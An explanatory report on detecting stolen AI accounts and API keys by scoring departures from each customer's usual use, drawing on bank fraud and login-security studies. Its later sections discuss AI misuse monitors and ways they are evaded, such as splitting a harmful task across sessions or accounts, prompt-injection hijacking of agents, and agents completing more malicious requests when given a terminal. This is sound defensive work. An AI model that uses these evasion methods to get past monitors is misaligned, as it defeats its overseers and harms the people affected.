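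Two studies report both recall and false positive rates, but for payment fraud in general rather than account takeover alone. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* set a false-alarm limit of 0.15% of honest payments. In the test, its model flagged 190 of 114,044 honest payments (0.167%) and caught 1,141 of 4,064 frauds (28% recall). *SecureBank* (2025) reports much better results, with 76 of 99 frauds caught (77%) and 31 of 56,863 honest payments flagged (0.055%).

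These results don't show that one method is nearly three times as good as the other, because the methods were tested on different data and 99 frauds is a small number. The data also appear to be old, since each test set is exactly one-fifth the size of a public file that researchers often reuse. One file covers European card payments from 2013, and the other covers online purchases and was released in 2019. Neither result shows what a working bank achieves today, and *SecureBank* states that its tests don't validate the system in a production bank.

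The precision figures need even more care. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* reports a precision of 86%, but fraud made up 3.4% of its test payments, compared with about 0.015% of European card payments by number in 2024. At that lower base rate, with the same recall and false positive rate, the formula given earlier puts precision at about 2.5%, or roughly 40 alarms for each real fraud. An AI provider doesn't know its base rate, so it can't borrow a bank's precision figure.

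### The same steps at an AI service

Each part of the bank's sequence has a counterpart at an AI provider, though some fit more closely than others. The chargeback in the last row is the reversal of a card payment after the customer disputes it.

| At a bank | At an AI service | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Login | A person logs in, or a program presents a key | A program gives no typing or pointer signals |
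| Payment | Agent run | A payment is one event, while a run unfolds over many requests |
| Payee | The system the agent acts on, such as a website or a company's network | The customer names a payee, but the provider has to work out the target from the text |
| Amount | Tokens spent, and separately the harm done | A cheap run can do great harm |
| Step-up check | Approval by the owner of the account or key | Often nobody is there to answer |
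| Chargeback | Disputed bill | The owner may dispute resale but never notice a quiet attack |

The reasoning about combined events carries over well. An organization's key may be used from an unfamiliar server because it has moved to a new cloud provider. Its agent may start work on an unfamiliar company's website because it has a new client. It is more worrying when the key is used from an unfamiliar server and the agent immediately starts work on an unfamiliar company's website than when either happens alone. A thief who removes billing limits, as Unit 42 describes, also resembles the bank thief who raises a transfer limit before sending money.

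A bank sees the main facts, the payee and the amount, before it releases the money, so it can decide once. But when an agent run begins, the provider may see only a request to read some files, and the name of the target may not appear until the fortieth step. The provider therefore has to keep updating its score as the run goes on. This also means it can still stop a break-in halfway through, before the agent has copied anything.

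AI providers could improve the step-up check by borrowing an idea from European payment codes. A fresh login proves who is there but doesn't approve any particular task. The provider could instead ask the owner to confirm a specific task, such as having an agent test the security of a named company's network. An owner who had never heard of that company would know at once that something was wrong.

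### Where the method stops fitting

The bank's method best fits a personal AI subscription, which one person normally uses through a browser that reveals something about the device. That person may also notice when their allowance disappears. The method fits much less well when a company builds products on an API key.

Most of the traffic on such a key comes from programs, which have no typing rhythm or pointer movements. Banks have this problem too, with companies whose software sends payments automatically. European rules let those payments skip strong customer authentication if they travel over secure corporate systems that offer equivalent protection. These payments made up more than a quarter of the online credit transfers that skipped the check in 2024, and fraud was around 0.0001% of their value, a tenth of the rate for credit transfers as a whole.

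Companies that pay this way may differ from other customers in many ways, so the secure channel may not explain the whole gap. Still, banks seem to deal with machine payments mainly by controlling who can use the channel. An ordinary API key works for anyone who has it. The short-lived tokens that Anthropic now offers are closer to the banks' approach, and for programs they may well be more useful than a more sophisticated risk score.

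An organization's account also combines the activity of many users. Drew and colleagues calculate how often each user's past activity involved a given browser, so someone who has always used Chrome looks unusual the first time they open Firefox. A shared API key has no single user's history to compare against. Three hundred employees and a customer-support chatbot might all use one key, and their combined activity could be so varied that a thief's would not look unusual. Business bank accounts can also have several authorized users, but the bank can record who approved each payment.

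The worst harm often falls on people who have no account with the provider. In the case of the French-speaking activist, the victims included political parties and media outlets, which had no bill to dispute and no reason to know which company's model the attacker was using. The keys' owners may not have noticed anything either, so the provider can't count on receiving a complaint like Maria's.

This makes the labels skewed as well as scarce. Suppose thieves hijack 100 accounts, 80 for resale and 20 for break-ins. Owners report 60 of the resale cases, because the bills are enormous, but only 2 of the break-ins. If the provider treats every unreported account as innocent, as a bank eventually treats undisputed payments, its training data will label 18 of the 20 break-ins as normal use.

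The provider would also overestimate its detector's recall. A detector that caught only the 60 reported resale cases would find 60 of the 62 known hijackings, so its recall would appear to be 97% when it was really 60%. Disputed bills are good evidence for training a resale detector, but a provider should not use them to judge how well it catches quiet attacks.

A service may have few labels to work with. At CrowdStrike, Drew and colleagues gathered 28 known cases over three months from earlier alerts, investigators' own finds and attacks staged by the company's security team. The model caught 39% of them and the rules caught 4%, but with so few cases the model's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 58%. The team had also tuned the model's weights on the same data, so the five-month live test is stronger evidence. If 28 cases were split evenly among five classes of attack,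 each class would have fewer than six.

The team's workaround would also suit an AI provider. The team used a method that finds unusual activity without needing labels, then had investigators rank the signs by how bad they considered them. The ranking matters because unusual activity is often innocent. For instance, the software may flag an employee connecting through a rare company network, which an investigator may recognize as normal.

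The harm a thief can do through an AI account also has no built-in limit. At a bank, Maria's balance and transfer limit restrict what he can take from her, and the bank can judge roughly what is at stake from the amount of each payment. A spending cap at an AI provider limits the owner's bill but does little to protect outsiders. A break-in that costs $40 in tokens could expose the records of 100,000 people, while an honest company might spend $40,000 summarizing its own documents. If the provider investigated the most expensive runs first, as a bank might with payments, it would look at the company before the break-in.

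## Learn each customer's normal use and score departures from it

Cost is a poor guide to harm, so a provider can instead choose which activity to investigate by comparing it with the customer's own past. This takes a baseline, which is a statistical description of how a customer or credential normally behaves, and a risk score that rises as new activity departs from that baseline. The provider can build both without reading prompts, although the content of requests adds evidence that usage records lack.

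### Records that describe use without its content

Each request leaves a record of where it came from, which program sent it and how large it was. The provider needs many of these details to bill customers and enforce rate limits. It can usually keep them even under zero data retention, a contract term under which it does not store a customer's prompts and outputs. These details can still reveal information about the customer. For example, the times of a company's requests may show when its staff work.

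| Record | What a thief may change | Why an honest customer may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Network: address, owner and country | Calls come from a reseller's or attacker's server | Moves to another cloud provider |
| Client software | A different program makes the calls | Updates or rewrites its own program |
| Hours of use | Calls arrive when the owner is normally quiet | Hires staff abroad or schedules a night job |
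| Models called | The key calls a costly model for the first time | Tries a new release |
| Request size | One-token tests, then long prompts | Starts summarizing long documents |
| Parallel calls | Many buyers' requests run at once | Gains users or runs a large batch |
| Spending | Jumps, or stays at the plan's limit | Grows |
| New keys | The thief creates spares to keep access | Starts a new project |
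| Limits and logging | The thief raises caps or turns off records | Prepares for a launch or cuts storage costs |

Some of these records are much easier to fake than others. A request normally includes a user agent, a short text that names the program and its version, but the caller can put anything in it. In *Who Are You?*, a study of logins at the professional network LinkedIn, Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016) rate the user agent as very easy to copy and the network address as moderately hard, because the thief needs a machine in the right place. A thief who has seen only one login can't easily copy the time between logins, but this measure was of little use because honest users and thieves had very similar intervals. The time of day may work better for a key that runs one job every night.

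The last two rows describe administrative actions, which are rare, so one of them can give a provider more information than a thousand ordinary calls. Google Cloud's *Persistence* describes an alarm that goes off when an identity performs an administrative action on AI services that it has never performed before or has not performed for a while. Google Cloud also offers alarms for AI use from a new region and for a dormant service account that becomes active again.

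Cloud companies have started to sell baselines specifically for AI use. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to Claude and other models through its Bedrock service. AWS announced a detector for AI workloads on July 14, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS Security Hub expands coverage to Microsoft Azure* (2026). AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types* describes one alarm that compares the model, the method of calling it, the network address and its owner, and the user agent with past use. Another alarm tracks the average number of input and output tokens, and goes off only when unusual volume coincides with other unusual signs. A separate AWS tool looks for unusual spending, and in August AWS extended it to other companies' models on Bedrock, including Claude (AWS, 2026).

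Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* describes similar alarms for changes in user agent, address range, login method and volume. Microsoft explains that past use can help where prompts don't, because someone running up a customer's bill may send harmless-looking prompts at a volume far outside the application's history.

These products send their alarms to the customer, and neither AWS nor Microsoft gives error rates for them. AWS rates both of its alarms as low severity by default, and Microsoft warns that valid requests can set off its access alarm. All the measured results come from other kinds of online service.

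### From records to a score

Suppose a call arrives on account u with features x, such as its network and its client. Either the owner made the call (L, for legitimate) or a thief did (A, for attack). Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, compares the two explanations:

p(A | x, u) / p(L | x, u) = [p(x, u | A) / p(x, u | L)] × [p(A) / p(L)]

The last factor depends only on how common theft is, so it is the same for every call. The provider can leave it out of the score and account for it when setting the alarm threshold. The remaining factor is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely a thief is to make such a call than the owner is. If the provider knew both probabilities exactly, no other score could catch more thefts at the same false positive rate.

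In practice it has to estimate them from thin data, so Freeman and colleagues make two simplifying assumptions. They treat the features as independent of each other, and they assume that a thief doesn't adapt the features to the particular victim. The score then becomes:

score = [product over all features k of p(A | xₖ) × p(xₖ) / p(xₖ | u, L)] × p(u | A) / p(u | L)

- p(xₖ) is the share of all customers' calls that have this value, such as this network.
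- p(xₖ | u, L) is the share of this account's own honest calls that have it.
- p(A | xₖ) is the value's reputation, meaning how often it goes with abuse of any kind.
- p(u | A) / p(u | L) compares how likely thieves are to target this account with how much its owner uses it.

The basic score doesn't require a list of past hijackings, so it suits a provider that has few on record. Surprisingly, if two networks are equally new to an account, the one that hardly any customer uses raises the score less than the popular one. This is because the formula is based on the assumption that a thief would rarely use the obscure network either. The reputation term is meant to correct this when the network is known for abuse.

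A value the account has never used would make the denominator zero and the score infinite. Freeman and colleagues avoid this by giving each unseen value a probability of 1 / (N + M), where N is the number of past events and M is an allowance for values that have not appeared yet.

### One call, worked by hand

Suppose a key has 10,000 past calls, 9,000 from one cloud network and 1,000 from four others, all made with the same client. A call then arrives from a network and a client that the key has never used. With M set at 10, the new network and the new client each get a probability of 1/10,010, or about 0.01%. This example leaves out reputation and the account's own factor, which is the same for every call on the key.

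| Value | Share of all customers' calls | Share of this key's calls | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual network | 5% | 90% | 0.056 |
| Usual client | 20% | 100% | 0.2 |
| New network | 0.1% | 0.01% | 10 |
| New client | 2% | 0.01% | 200 |

An ordinary call scores 0.056 × 0.2, or about 0.011. A call from a new network with the usual client scores 2, and a call from a new client on the usual network scores 11. When both are new, the call scores 10 × 200 = 2,000, about 180,000 times as much as an ordinary call.

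A score of 2,000 still doesn't mean the key was probably stolen. If thieves make one call in a million, the odds of theft are only about 1 in 500. The independence assumption also exaggerates the score. A customer who moves to a new cloud provider may well install a new client on the same day, and the formula counts this as two separate coincidences.

API calls also pose a problem that logins don't, because one program could make all 10,000 calls in an afternoon, and the provider would learn little from them about where the customer might call from next week. If the calls instead fell on 100 different days and the provider counted days, each unseen value would get a probability of 1/110. The same suspicious call would then score about 0.24, only about 20 times as much as an ordinary one. Days are probably the better unit for networks and clients, because a customer chooses these far less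 often than a program makes a call.

CrowdStrike's detector of people misusing its security platform estimates the account's own share in a different way. Drew and colleagues calculate it as:

P(attribute = x | user) = (N(x, user) + α) / (N(user) + β)

Here N(x, user) is the number of the user's past events with the value x, and N(user) is the total number of their past events. The constant β is 1, and the constant α is the number of new values that have appeared for the user divided by the number of events, so a user who often changes devices looks less strange when they change again.

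For the invented key, five networks in 10,000 calls give an α of 0.0005. The new network therefore has a probability of 0.0005/10,001, or about 1 in 20 million. The key has used only one client, so the new client's probability is about 1 in 100 million. If the provider put these probabilities into the likelihood ratio, the score would be about 40 billion instead of 2,000. CrowdStrike feeds them into another model instead of multiplying them, and in that model any number so close to zero should have much the same effect.

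A raw score therefore means little until the provider compares it with the scores of honest traffic. Detection can also depend heavily on how the model treats unseen values. When Freeman and colleagues allowed for many more unseen addresses, the recall of one version of their model rose from 43% to 88% at the same 10% false positive rate.

The model also arranges addresses in levels. If an account has never used an address, the model checks whether it has used others owned by the same organization, then others in the same wider network, then others in the same country. This should help with customers on rented cloud servers, whose addresses may change daily while the cloud provider stays the same.

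### What such scores catch at login

Freeman and colleagues tested their score on LinkedIn logins from January to June 2015, using the previous six months as history. LinkedIn's security team supplied a set of hijacked accounts, and the researchers added a botnet attack (one run from many infected computers) and about 300,000 legitimate logins.

A rule that flags any login from a new country stopped 99% of the botnet's attempts. It was nearly useless for the other stolen accounts, because 93.3% of the thieves' logins came from a country the owner had logged in from before. These accounts had by definition got past LinkedIn's existing defenses, which already checked the country, so they were harder to detect than the average stolen account. The new score caught 77% of these accounts and 95% of the botnet's attempts at a false positive rate of 10%. At that rate, one honest login in ten would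 face an extra check, which a social network may accept more easily than a company whose programs run with nobody present to complete it.

Combining the signals accounted for much of the gain. Across both kinds of attack, using the address alone caught 44% and using the user agent alone caught 47%. Multiplying the two together caught 75%, and this rose to 89% when the researchers used known thefts to weight them.

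Reputation scores helped most against careful thieves. In a simulation where the thief copied the victim's user agent and connected from the same country, the model caught 74% of these attacks with reputation scores and 19% without them.

Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022), in *Pump Up Password Security!*, tested almost the same score on a much larger service. Their data covered 3.3 million users and 31.3 million login attempts at the Norwegian telecom company Telenor between February 2020 and February 2021. They simulated several attackers, including a "targeted" one with a Norwegian address and a popular kind of device. They also replayed 87 real takeovers that Telenor's security team had found. The table shows how often a typical user with 12 past logins would face an extra check.

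| Attacks caught | Extra check for the typical honest user |
|---|---|
| 99.5% of simulated targeted attacks | Every 2.4 logins |
| 99% of simulated targeted attacks | Every 4 logins |
| 98% of simulated targeted attacks | Every 6 logins |
| 78% of real takeovers | Every 6 logins |
| 83% of real takeovers | Every 1.7 logins |
| 90% of real takeovers | Every login |

At one check every six logins, the score caught 98% of the simulated attacks but only 78% of the real ones. The real-attack figure is based on 87 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 86%, and it excludes takeovers that nobody at Telenor noticed. The gap is a good reason to distrust a detector tested only on attacks its builders invented. Catching 90% of the real attacks would have meant checking the typical user at every login, where the score has no advantage over asking everyone for a second proof.

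The two studies disagree about whether data on past attacks improves the score. Reputation scores helped at LinkedIn, where they drew on abuse across the whole site and not just failed logins. At Telenor, adding counts of the addresses and user agents in failed logins made the score worse. Wiefling and colleagues suggest that attackers had probably chosen popular addresses and user agents, so honest users with the same ones looked suspicious. An AI provider should probably test any list of bad networks against honest traffic before adding it to the score, especially if the list includes large cloud companies.

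### Whose history to compare with

A provider can keep a baseline for each key, each user or each organization. A key used for one job has a regular pattern of use, so a small departure is easy to notice. Suppose an invoicing program makes 2,000 calls a day, give or take 200, in an organization that makes a million a day, give or take 100,000. If a thief adds 3,000 calls a day to the program's key, the increase is 15 times the key's usual variation but only 3% of the organization's.

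For a personal subscription or key, a baseline for the individual user makes the most sense. An organization's baseline is the least precise, but it is the only one that already exists when someone creates a key. It can also reduce false alarms, because an address that is new for one employee may be one that many colleagues already use. Microsoft's check for suspicious travel between logins, for example, ignores locations that other people in the organization regularly use. But this also makes a thief working from inside the company's network less likely to be flagged.

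AWS keeps separate profiles for the identity that made a call and for the whole account, and grades each past behaviour by how often it occurred, from less than monthly to at least weekly. A provider could also combine the two histories to estimate what share of a key's calls should come from a given network. Suppose the organization's history counts as much as 100 of the key's own calls. A new key has made 20 calls, and its next call comes from a network it has never used but that carries 30% of the organization's traffic. The estimated share for that network is (100 × 0.3) / (20 + 100), or 25%, so the call is unremarkable. If the key had already made 10,000 calls without using that network, the estimate would be 0.3%, and the same call would be much more unusual.

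New keys need this kind of help because building a baseline for each one takes time. Microsoft allows 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes first, to learn a person's habits, and between 2 and 60 days to learn a program's. The keys that Anthropic issues in the entry tier of its cyber program expire after seven days, so many would stop working before such a detector had learned their normal use. The provider should attach the history to the service account or project behind the keys, so that replacing keys, which is good security practice, doesn't erase it.

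The same approach helps when a thief uses an administrator's login to create a key. The new key has no history, but its use can be compared with the organization's past use. A key that starts making calls minutes after its creation, from a network nobody in the company has used, should get a high score.

Infrequent use causes a similar problem. In the Telenor study, a setting that blocked 99% of targeted attacks checked daily users at about every fourth login, but checked people who logged in weekly or less almost every time, because their browsers and IP addresses had more time to change between logins. Scores also fell as an account's history grew, so Wiefling and colleagues recommend starting with a high threshold and lowering it as the history grows. The high initial threshold reduces false alarms for new customers but protects them less.

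### Growth and launches

Honest growth can look like theft if the baseline is too old. A customer whose use grows by 10% a week will, every week, be about 80% above its average for the previous three months. The provider can instead compare this week with last week and the recent trend. But a baseline that adapts quickly is easier for a thief to shift by increasing use gradually.

A product launch can multiply a customer's traffic overnight, but the customer often keeps using the same servers, client and model. A stolen key is usually used from someone else's server. AWS's requirement that unusual volume coincide with another unusual sign is therefore sensible, although it could miss malware that runs a customer's own tools from the customer's own network.

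During launches, engineers also repair things by hand and move software between servers. Elastic's *Unusual City For a GCP Event* (2025), a ready-made alarm for Google's cloud logs, lists manual troubleshooting and reconfiguration among the innocent reasons it may go off. A provider could let customers announce a launch in advance, so that a jump in volume counts for less that week. A thief with an administrator's login could also announce a launch, so a second administrator should confirm it.

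When a popular model is released, the likelihood ratio can set off alarms for thousands of customers who are only upgrading. Suppose the new model soon receives 20% of all customers' calls. When the invented key with 10,000 past calls first uses it, that feature alone has a ratio of 0.2 × 10,010, or about 2,000, the same as the suspicious call in the worked example. To prevent these false alarms, the provider should measure the share of established keys that try the model that week and use that share as the probability for keys that haven't tried it yet.

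### A working detector with few known cases

CrowdStrike's system shows how a company can add expert judgment to baselines when it has hardly any confirmed cases to learn from. It draws on five sources of data:

- the user's browser and device
- actions on the platform that could be abused, such as dismissing a security alert
- the network address, including whether it belongs to a VPN, a service that hides a user's location
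- facts about the customer, such as its number of employees
- open security tickets about the same user

The first stage is an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the records at random points, for example into those with fewer than three new devices and those with three or more. Unusual records take fewer splits to separate from all the others, so the number of splits measures how unusual a record is. In the historical data, the most unusual 20% of records contained every known case, and the most unusual 2.5% contained about 40% of the known cases.

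Wiefling and colleagues tried the same method on the Telenor logins and rejected it. An average user had only about four records, and most of the data consisted of categories such as browser names, which have no natural order. The method rated almost every login as risky unless all its features matched the user's past ones. CrowdStrike first turns browser and device categories into probabilities, which probably helps. A busy API key would supply far more records than a Telenor user, so the method could work better there.

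In the second stage, the system scores how bad the unusual activity is. Investigators ranked each sign on a scale from "somewhat good" to "extremely bad". They ranked the creation of a new user "slightly bad", a suspicious VPN "very bad", and a link to a known attacker "extremely bad". The system then scores each data source separately. The worst rank present adds the most to the score, lower ranks add a little, and good signs subtract from it.

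Each additional sign of the same rank adds less to the score. If n signs are present, the rank contributes W × (1 − e^(−an)), where W is its weight and a is a constant that sets how quickly the effect levels off. If a is 1, for example, one sign gives 63% of the full weight, two give 86% and three give 95%. Fifty mildly odd actions therefore can't outscore one extremely bad sign, provided the weights of their ranks are far enough apart.

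The system then takes a weighted sum of the five scores and the anomaly score and rescales it to a number s between 0 and 1. The final risk score is s / (1 + w × (1 − anomaly score)), where w is another weight. If w is 1, an s of 0.6 stays at 0.6 for the most unusual activity, which has an anomaly score of 1, and falls to 0.4 when the anomaly score is 0.5. The company set its alarm threshold to limit how many cases its investigators would have to review.

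The evidence for this design is encouraging but limited. The model caught 39% of the 28 past cases, compared with 4% for the rules, and raised 30% fewer alerts. But the rules' figure has a 95% confidence interval of 1% to 18%, and the researchers had tuned the model on those same cases. Some of the cases came from security tickets, which the model also takes as input, so some of its detections may reflect suspicions staff already had. Drew and colleagues don't report how well it works without the tickets.

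The five-month live test avoids the tuning problem. Precision was 13.3% for the model (interval 9% to 19%) and 3.7% for the rules (3% to 5%). The intervals don't overlap, so the model's advantage is probably real. Recall is unknown because the test couldn't identify cases that both the model and the rules missed.

An AI provider could copy the structure more easily than the details. Calls made with an API key have no browser to fingerprint, and AI services have no exact equivalent of dismissing a security alert, though deleting logs or removing a spending limit might serve as a similar signal.

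### How long the provider has

Baselines work better with more evidence, but waiting for it gives the thief more time. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Attacker Activity in Compromised Enterprise Accounts* (Shah, Ho and colleagues, 2020) examined 159 hijacked Microsoft Office 365 business accounts in 111 organizations between August 2019 and January 2020. The time between the thief's first and last known logins was at least a day in 51% of the accounts and at least a week in 37%.

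To separate the thief's logins from the owner's, the researchers built a simple baseline of countries, states or provinces, and devices from one month of logins. That month ended a month before the first alarm, to avoid including the thief's logins in the baseline. A login counted as the thief's if it came from a new country, or from a new state or province on a new kind of device. In a manual check of 20 accounts, this rule had a precision of 94% and a false positive rate of 11%.

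Those figures describe logins in accounts already known to be hijacked, where thieves' logins are common. If only one login in 1,000 were a thief's, a false positive rate of 11% would push precision below 1%, even with perfect recall. The rule is useful for reconstructing what a thief did, but it would raise too many false alarms if used to monitor all customers.

It also had no history to use for 276 of the original 989 hijacked accounts, because their companies had joined the security service too recently. It found no thief in another 60 accounts. The researchers looked closely at ten of these, and in six the thieves had logged in only from states or provinces that the owner also used.

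Most of the thieves behaved much like the owners in other ways. They used only email programs in 78% of the accounts, and someone changed the password around the time of the thief's activity in only two of the 159. An alarm for rare administrative actions would have missed nearly all of them. Such an alarm is still worth having at AI services, where some thieves create keys and remove limits, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that an account is safe.

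In 50 of the accounts, the thief's activity stopped for at least a day and then resumed from mostly different places and networks. The researchers suspect that one group broke in and sold the access to another. A stolen AI key might follow the same pattern, with a one-token test followed three weeks later by a reseller's traffic. A detector that discards the test as a single odd call would lose its earliest warning.

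A provider therefore needs both a daily score and a faster, cruder one that runs on every call. The daily score, which adds up weak signs over a week or more, could have caught the activist who used stolen keys for a month. It would have been too slow to catch the reseller that made half a million calls in under eight hours.

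## Compare the agent's work with the customer's own work

Neither the daily score nor the faster one reflects what the customer's agents are doing. Suppose a bakery uses its API key to answer customers' emails and plan flour orders. One night an agent on that key starts scanning computer networks in another country, looking for ways in. Each request could be lawful, because companies scan their own networks all the time, but a bakery has almost no reason to send them. A security firm that tests clients' networks might send the same requests every day.

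The provider needs to determine whether such work is harmful and whether it differs from the customer's own work. The table shows what a check for each would catch and miss.

| | Like this customer's past work | Unlike this customer's past work |
|---|---|---|
| Looks harmful | A security firm's key scans a network. The harm check flags it, usually wrongly. The comparison misses it, even if a thief is doing the scanning. | The bakery's key scans foreign networks. Both checks flag it. |
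| Looks harmless | The bakery's key answers customers' emails. Neither check flags it, even if a thief is copying the bakery's routine. | The bakery's key does homework for a reseller's buyers. Only the comparison flags it, and it would also flag an honest new project. |

A provider does better to weigh the results of the two checks together as evidence than to flag an account whenever either check flags it, or only when both do. Acting on either flag will bother many innocent customers. If the harm check flags 1% of innocent accounts and the comparison flags 2%, the total could reach 3%. Requiring both flags spares most of those customers but misses nearly all resale.

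### Signals in the work

The subject of the work is the most obvious thing to compare. *LeakSealer* (2025) describes a method that groups past conversations with an AI application by meaning and maps what people use it for. The map could show, for example, that some users of a recipe service use it to suggest medications.

A provider could compare this week's mix of subjects with the customer's past mix. One common measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two mixes are identical and about 0.69 when they have nothing in common:

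JS = ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / mᵢ), with mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ) / 2

Here pᵢ is the share of past work on subject i, and qᵢ is its share this week. Suppose the bakery's past work is 80% emails and 20% flour orders. If network scanning is half of this week's work, the divergence is 0.22. If it is 1%, the divergence is 0.0035, and an ordinary busy week could easily produce more than that. Averaging hides small amounts of misuse, so the provider should also score each task separately and keep the strangest ones.

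The language of an account's requests can change too. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, whose operators wrote instructions in Simplified Chinese and asked for comments in English by supposed Americans. OpenAI doesn't say that these accounts were hijacked, but a thief could create the same kind of mismatch between languages on a stolen account, and so could a translation agency doing its normal work. Writing style can also be a clue. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a method that looks for sudden changes in a user's style to find online accounts that have been sold or automated. This would suit a personal subscription better than a key behind a public chatbot, which already carries messages in thousands of people's styles.

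A business's program usually includes a system prompt, or standing instructions, in every request, along with a list of tools the model may call. Both normally change only when a developer updates the program. A thief who has the key but not the program doesn't know the old prompt, so it is worth checking a key if its requests have had the same prompt for months and suddenly have a different one, with a shell added to the tools. The provider could store a short fingerprint of the prompt instead of its text, but even a one-word edit would change the fingerprint. Off-the-shelf coding agents are harder to judge because their system prompts are much the same for every user.

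The tool list also affects how much harm a request can do. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave several models the same common malicious requests in two settings. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 4% of them as a chatbot and 21% when it could use a terminal.

An agent's targets may be the best signal of misuse. The provider can extract website names, network addresses and company names from the tool calls, then check whether the customer owns them, has worked on them before or has any business with them. The ShinyHunters affiliates, for example, used one stolen key against a retail chain, an identity service and a nonprofit, and few ordinary companies would have reason to work on all three.

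Many legitimate agents visit thousands of unfamiliar websites, so the provider should distinguish reading a page from trying to log in or scanning for weaknesses. A security firm has a legitimate reason to probe new targets each time it takes on a client. It could register each client's domains before a test starts, so that only unregistered targets would raise the score.

### The order of tool calls

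The order in which an agent uses its tools can help distinguish a thief's work from the customer's, even when both use the same tools. The bakery's backup program might read a file, compress it and upload it to the same storage every night, while a thief's agent might read hundreds of files before it uploads anything.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested how much the order of an agent's tool calls helps detect hijacking. The agents in their study were hijacked through prompt injection, so the results are only indirect evidence about stolen accounts. They trained detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions. A detector that used tool counts and simple features such as session length scored an attacked session higher than an innocent one 88% of the time. A detector that also used the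 order of the calls did so 94% of the time.

The better detector caught 68% of attacks and flagged 4.5% of innocent sessions. If attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions, only 24% of its alarms would be correct. If they had hijacked one session in 1,000, only about 1.5% of its alarms would be correct.

Precision also depends on how closely innocent sessions resemble attacks. At the 2% attack rate, the simpler detector's precision was 11.7% when all the innocent sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when they were all hard to tell from attacks. A provider with many security firms among its customers should expect precision closer to the lower figure.

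None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than guessing on a second benchmark, AgentDojo, partly because the tools were unfamiliar. Hiding all the tool names in AgentDrift lowered the order-based detector's score from 94% to 67%. Customers can name their own tools, so a provider would constantly see unfamiliar names. This is a good reason to compare each customer's sequences with that customer's own past instead of relying on one general model of an attack.

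AlignmentCheck, a monitor not trained on either benchmark, did much better on AgentDojo, at 93%. It uses a language model to judge whether the agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. On a stolen account, though, the user is the thief and the agent does what the thief asks, so even a perfect monitor of this kind would flag nothing. To detect the thief, a provider would have to give the monitor a description of the customer's usual work in place of the user's request, which Abbasi and colleagues did not test.

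### From single prompts to whole sessions

A request to click a button on a website could be part of a software test or of a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic tells such cases apart. A model first summarizes each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, in a few hundred tokens. It then condenses hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, into a report that rates the possible harm and cites examples for a human reviewer to check.

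Anthropic's staff judged 96% of the individual summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the use was harmful. These figures cover only the summaries, and Sumers and colleagues give no recall or false positive rate for the final ratings. The reports would suit a comparison well because a model could read this week's report alongside last month's and list what is new. However, a summary of ten thousand requests might leave out a thief's ten, and reading customers' work at all intrudes on their privacy.

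Tian and colleagues found that summarizing in this way improved monitoring by up to 13%. Their monitors, which ran on models from 2024 and 2025, typically caught between 65% and 85% of 52 malicious computer tasks. One monitor was given only the commands and did not flag an agent that was copying a user's pictures into another folder, because this looks the same as a backup. When it was also given the agent's written reasoning, it identified the copying as preparation for a theft. The percentages cover only malicious tasks, so they don't show how many innocent tasks the monitors would flag.

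A thief can also split a job across sessions, so that one produces a login page, another an email and a third the link between them. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested this on nine models with a phishing task and a weapons task. Over 1,080 runs, the attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time in a single prompt, 26% over several turns of one conversation and 37.4% when split across separate sessions.

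The detector Magnet keeps an inventory of the capabilities that the agent has produced for each user. After every session, a model compares the agent's output with an expert-written list of capabilities, such as "credential capture form", and marks each one as present or absent. A capability stays in the inventory once any session has produced it. Magnet flags the user when the inventory contains enough of the capabilities that a known attack needs.

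On 336 scenarios, a detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6% of the attacks, while Magnet caught 75.0%. Both had a precision of about 95%, but the test set was balanced between attacks and innocent use, and real traffic is not. *Magnet* also assumes that each user ID stands for one person. On a shared company key, one employee may build a login page while another writes code for sending email, which could fill up the inventory of capabilities when no attack is under way. To detect hijacking, the provider should probably look at which capabilities are new this week and ignore those the customer has had for a year.

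Tracking a user across sessions doesn't catch every attack either. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that attacks split into smaller parts could often get past a monitor that tracked users this way.

The timing of an alarm also matters, because a provider can't recall data that a thief has already copied. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measured timing on about 6,200 synthetic transcripts. With false positives limited to 10%, which is still far too high for most services, most monitors caught 78% to 96% of harmful tasks that a user had split into innocent-looking parts. But the monitors that judged the agent's actions raised their first alarm between the first harmful step and the completion of the task in only 33% to 50% of cases. Most of their other alarms came too early, often while the agent was still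 preparing.

An early alarm may be welcome on a stolen account, since the thief has no right to any of the work. The benchmark's treatment of refusals needs a similar adjustment. It counts an alarm as false if the agent refuses the first harmful request, and on most models the monitors flagged 28% to 48% of such transcripts. A hijack detector should keep these alarms, because a request for stolen passwords made with a bakery's key is suspicious whether or not the agent agrees to help.

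*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) addresses attackers who spread one cyberattack over several accounts. The system groups each new request with similar requests from all users. When a group collects enough mildly suspicious material, a language model reads the worst examples together. In simulated traffic with 100 innocent conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 65.8% of attacks and wrongly refused 1.47% of innocent conversations, or about 400 in a stream of 27,200. A monitor that checked one conversation at a time caught 55% of attacks at the same false positive rate.

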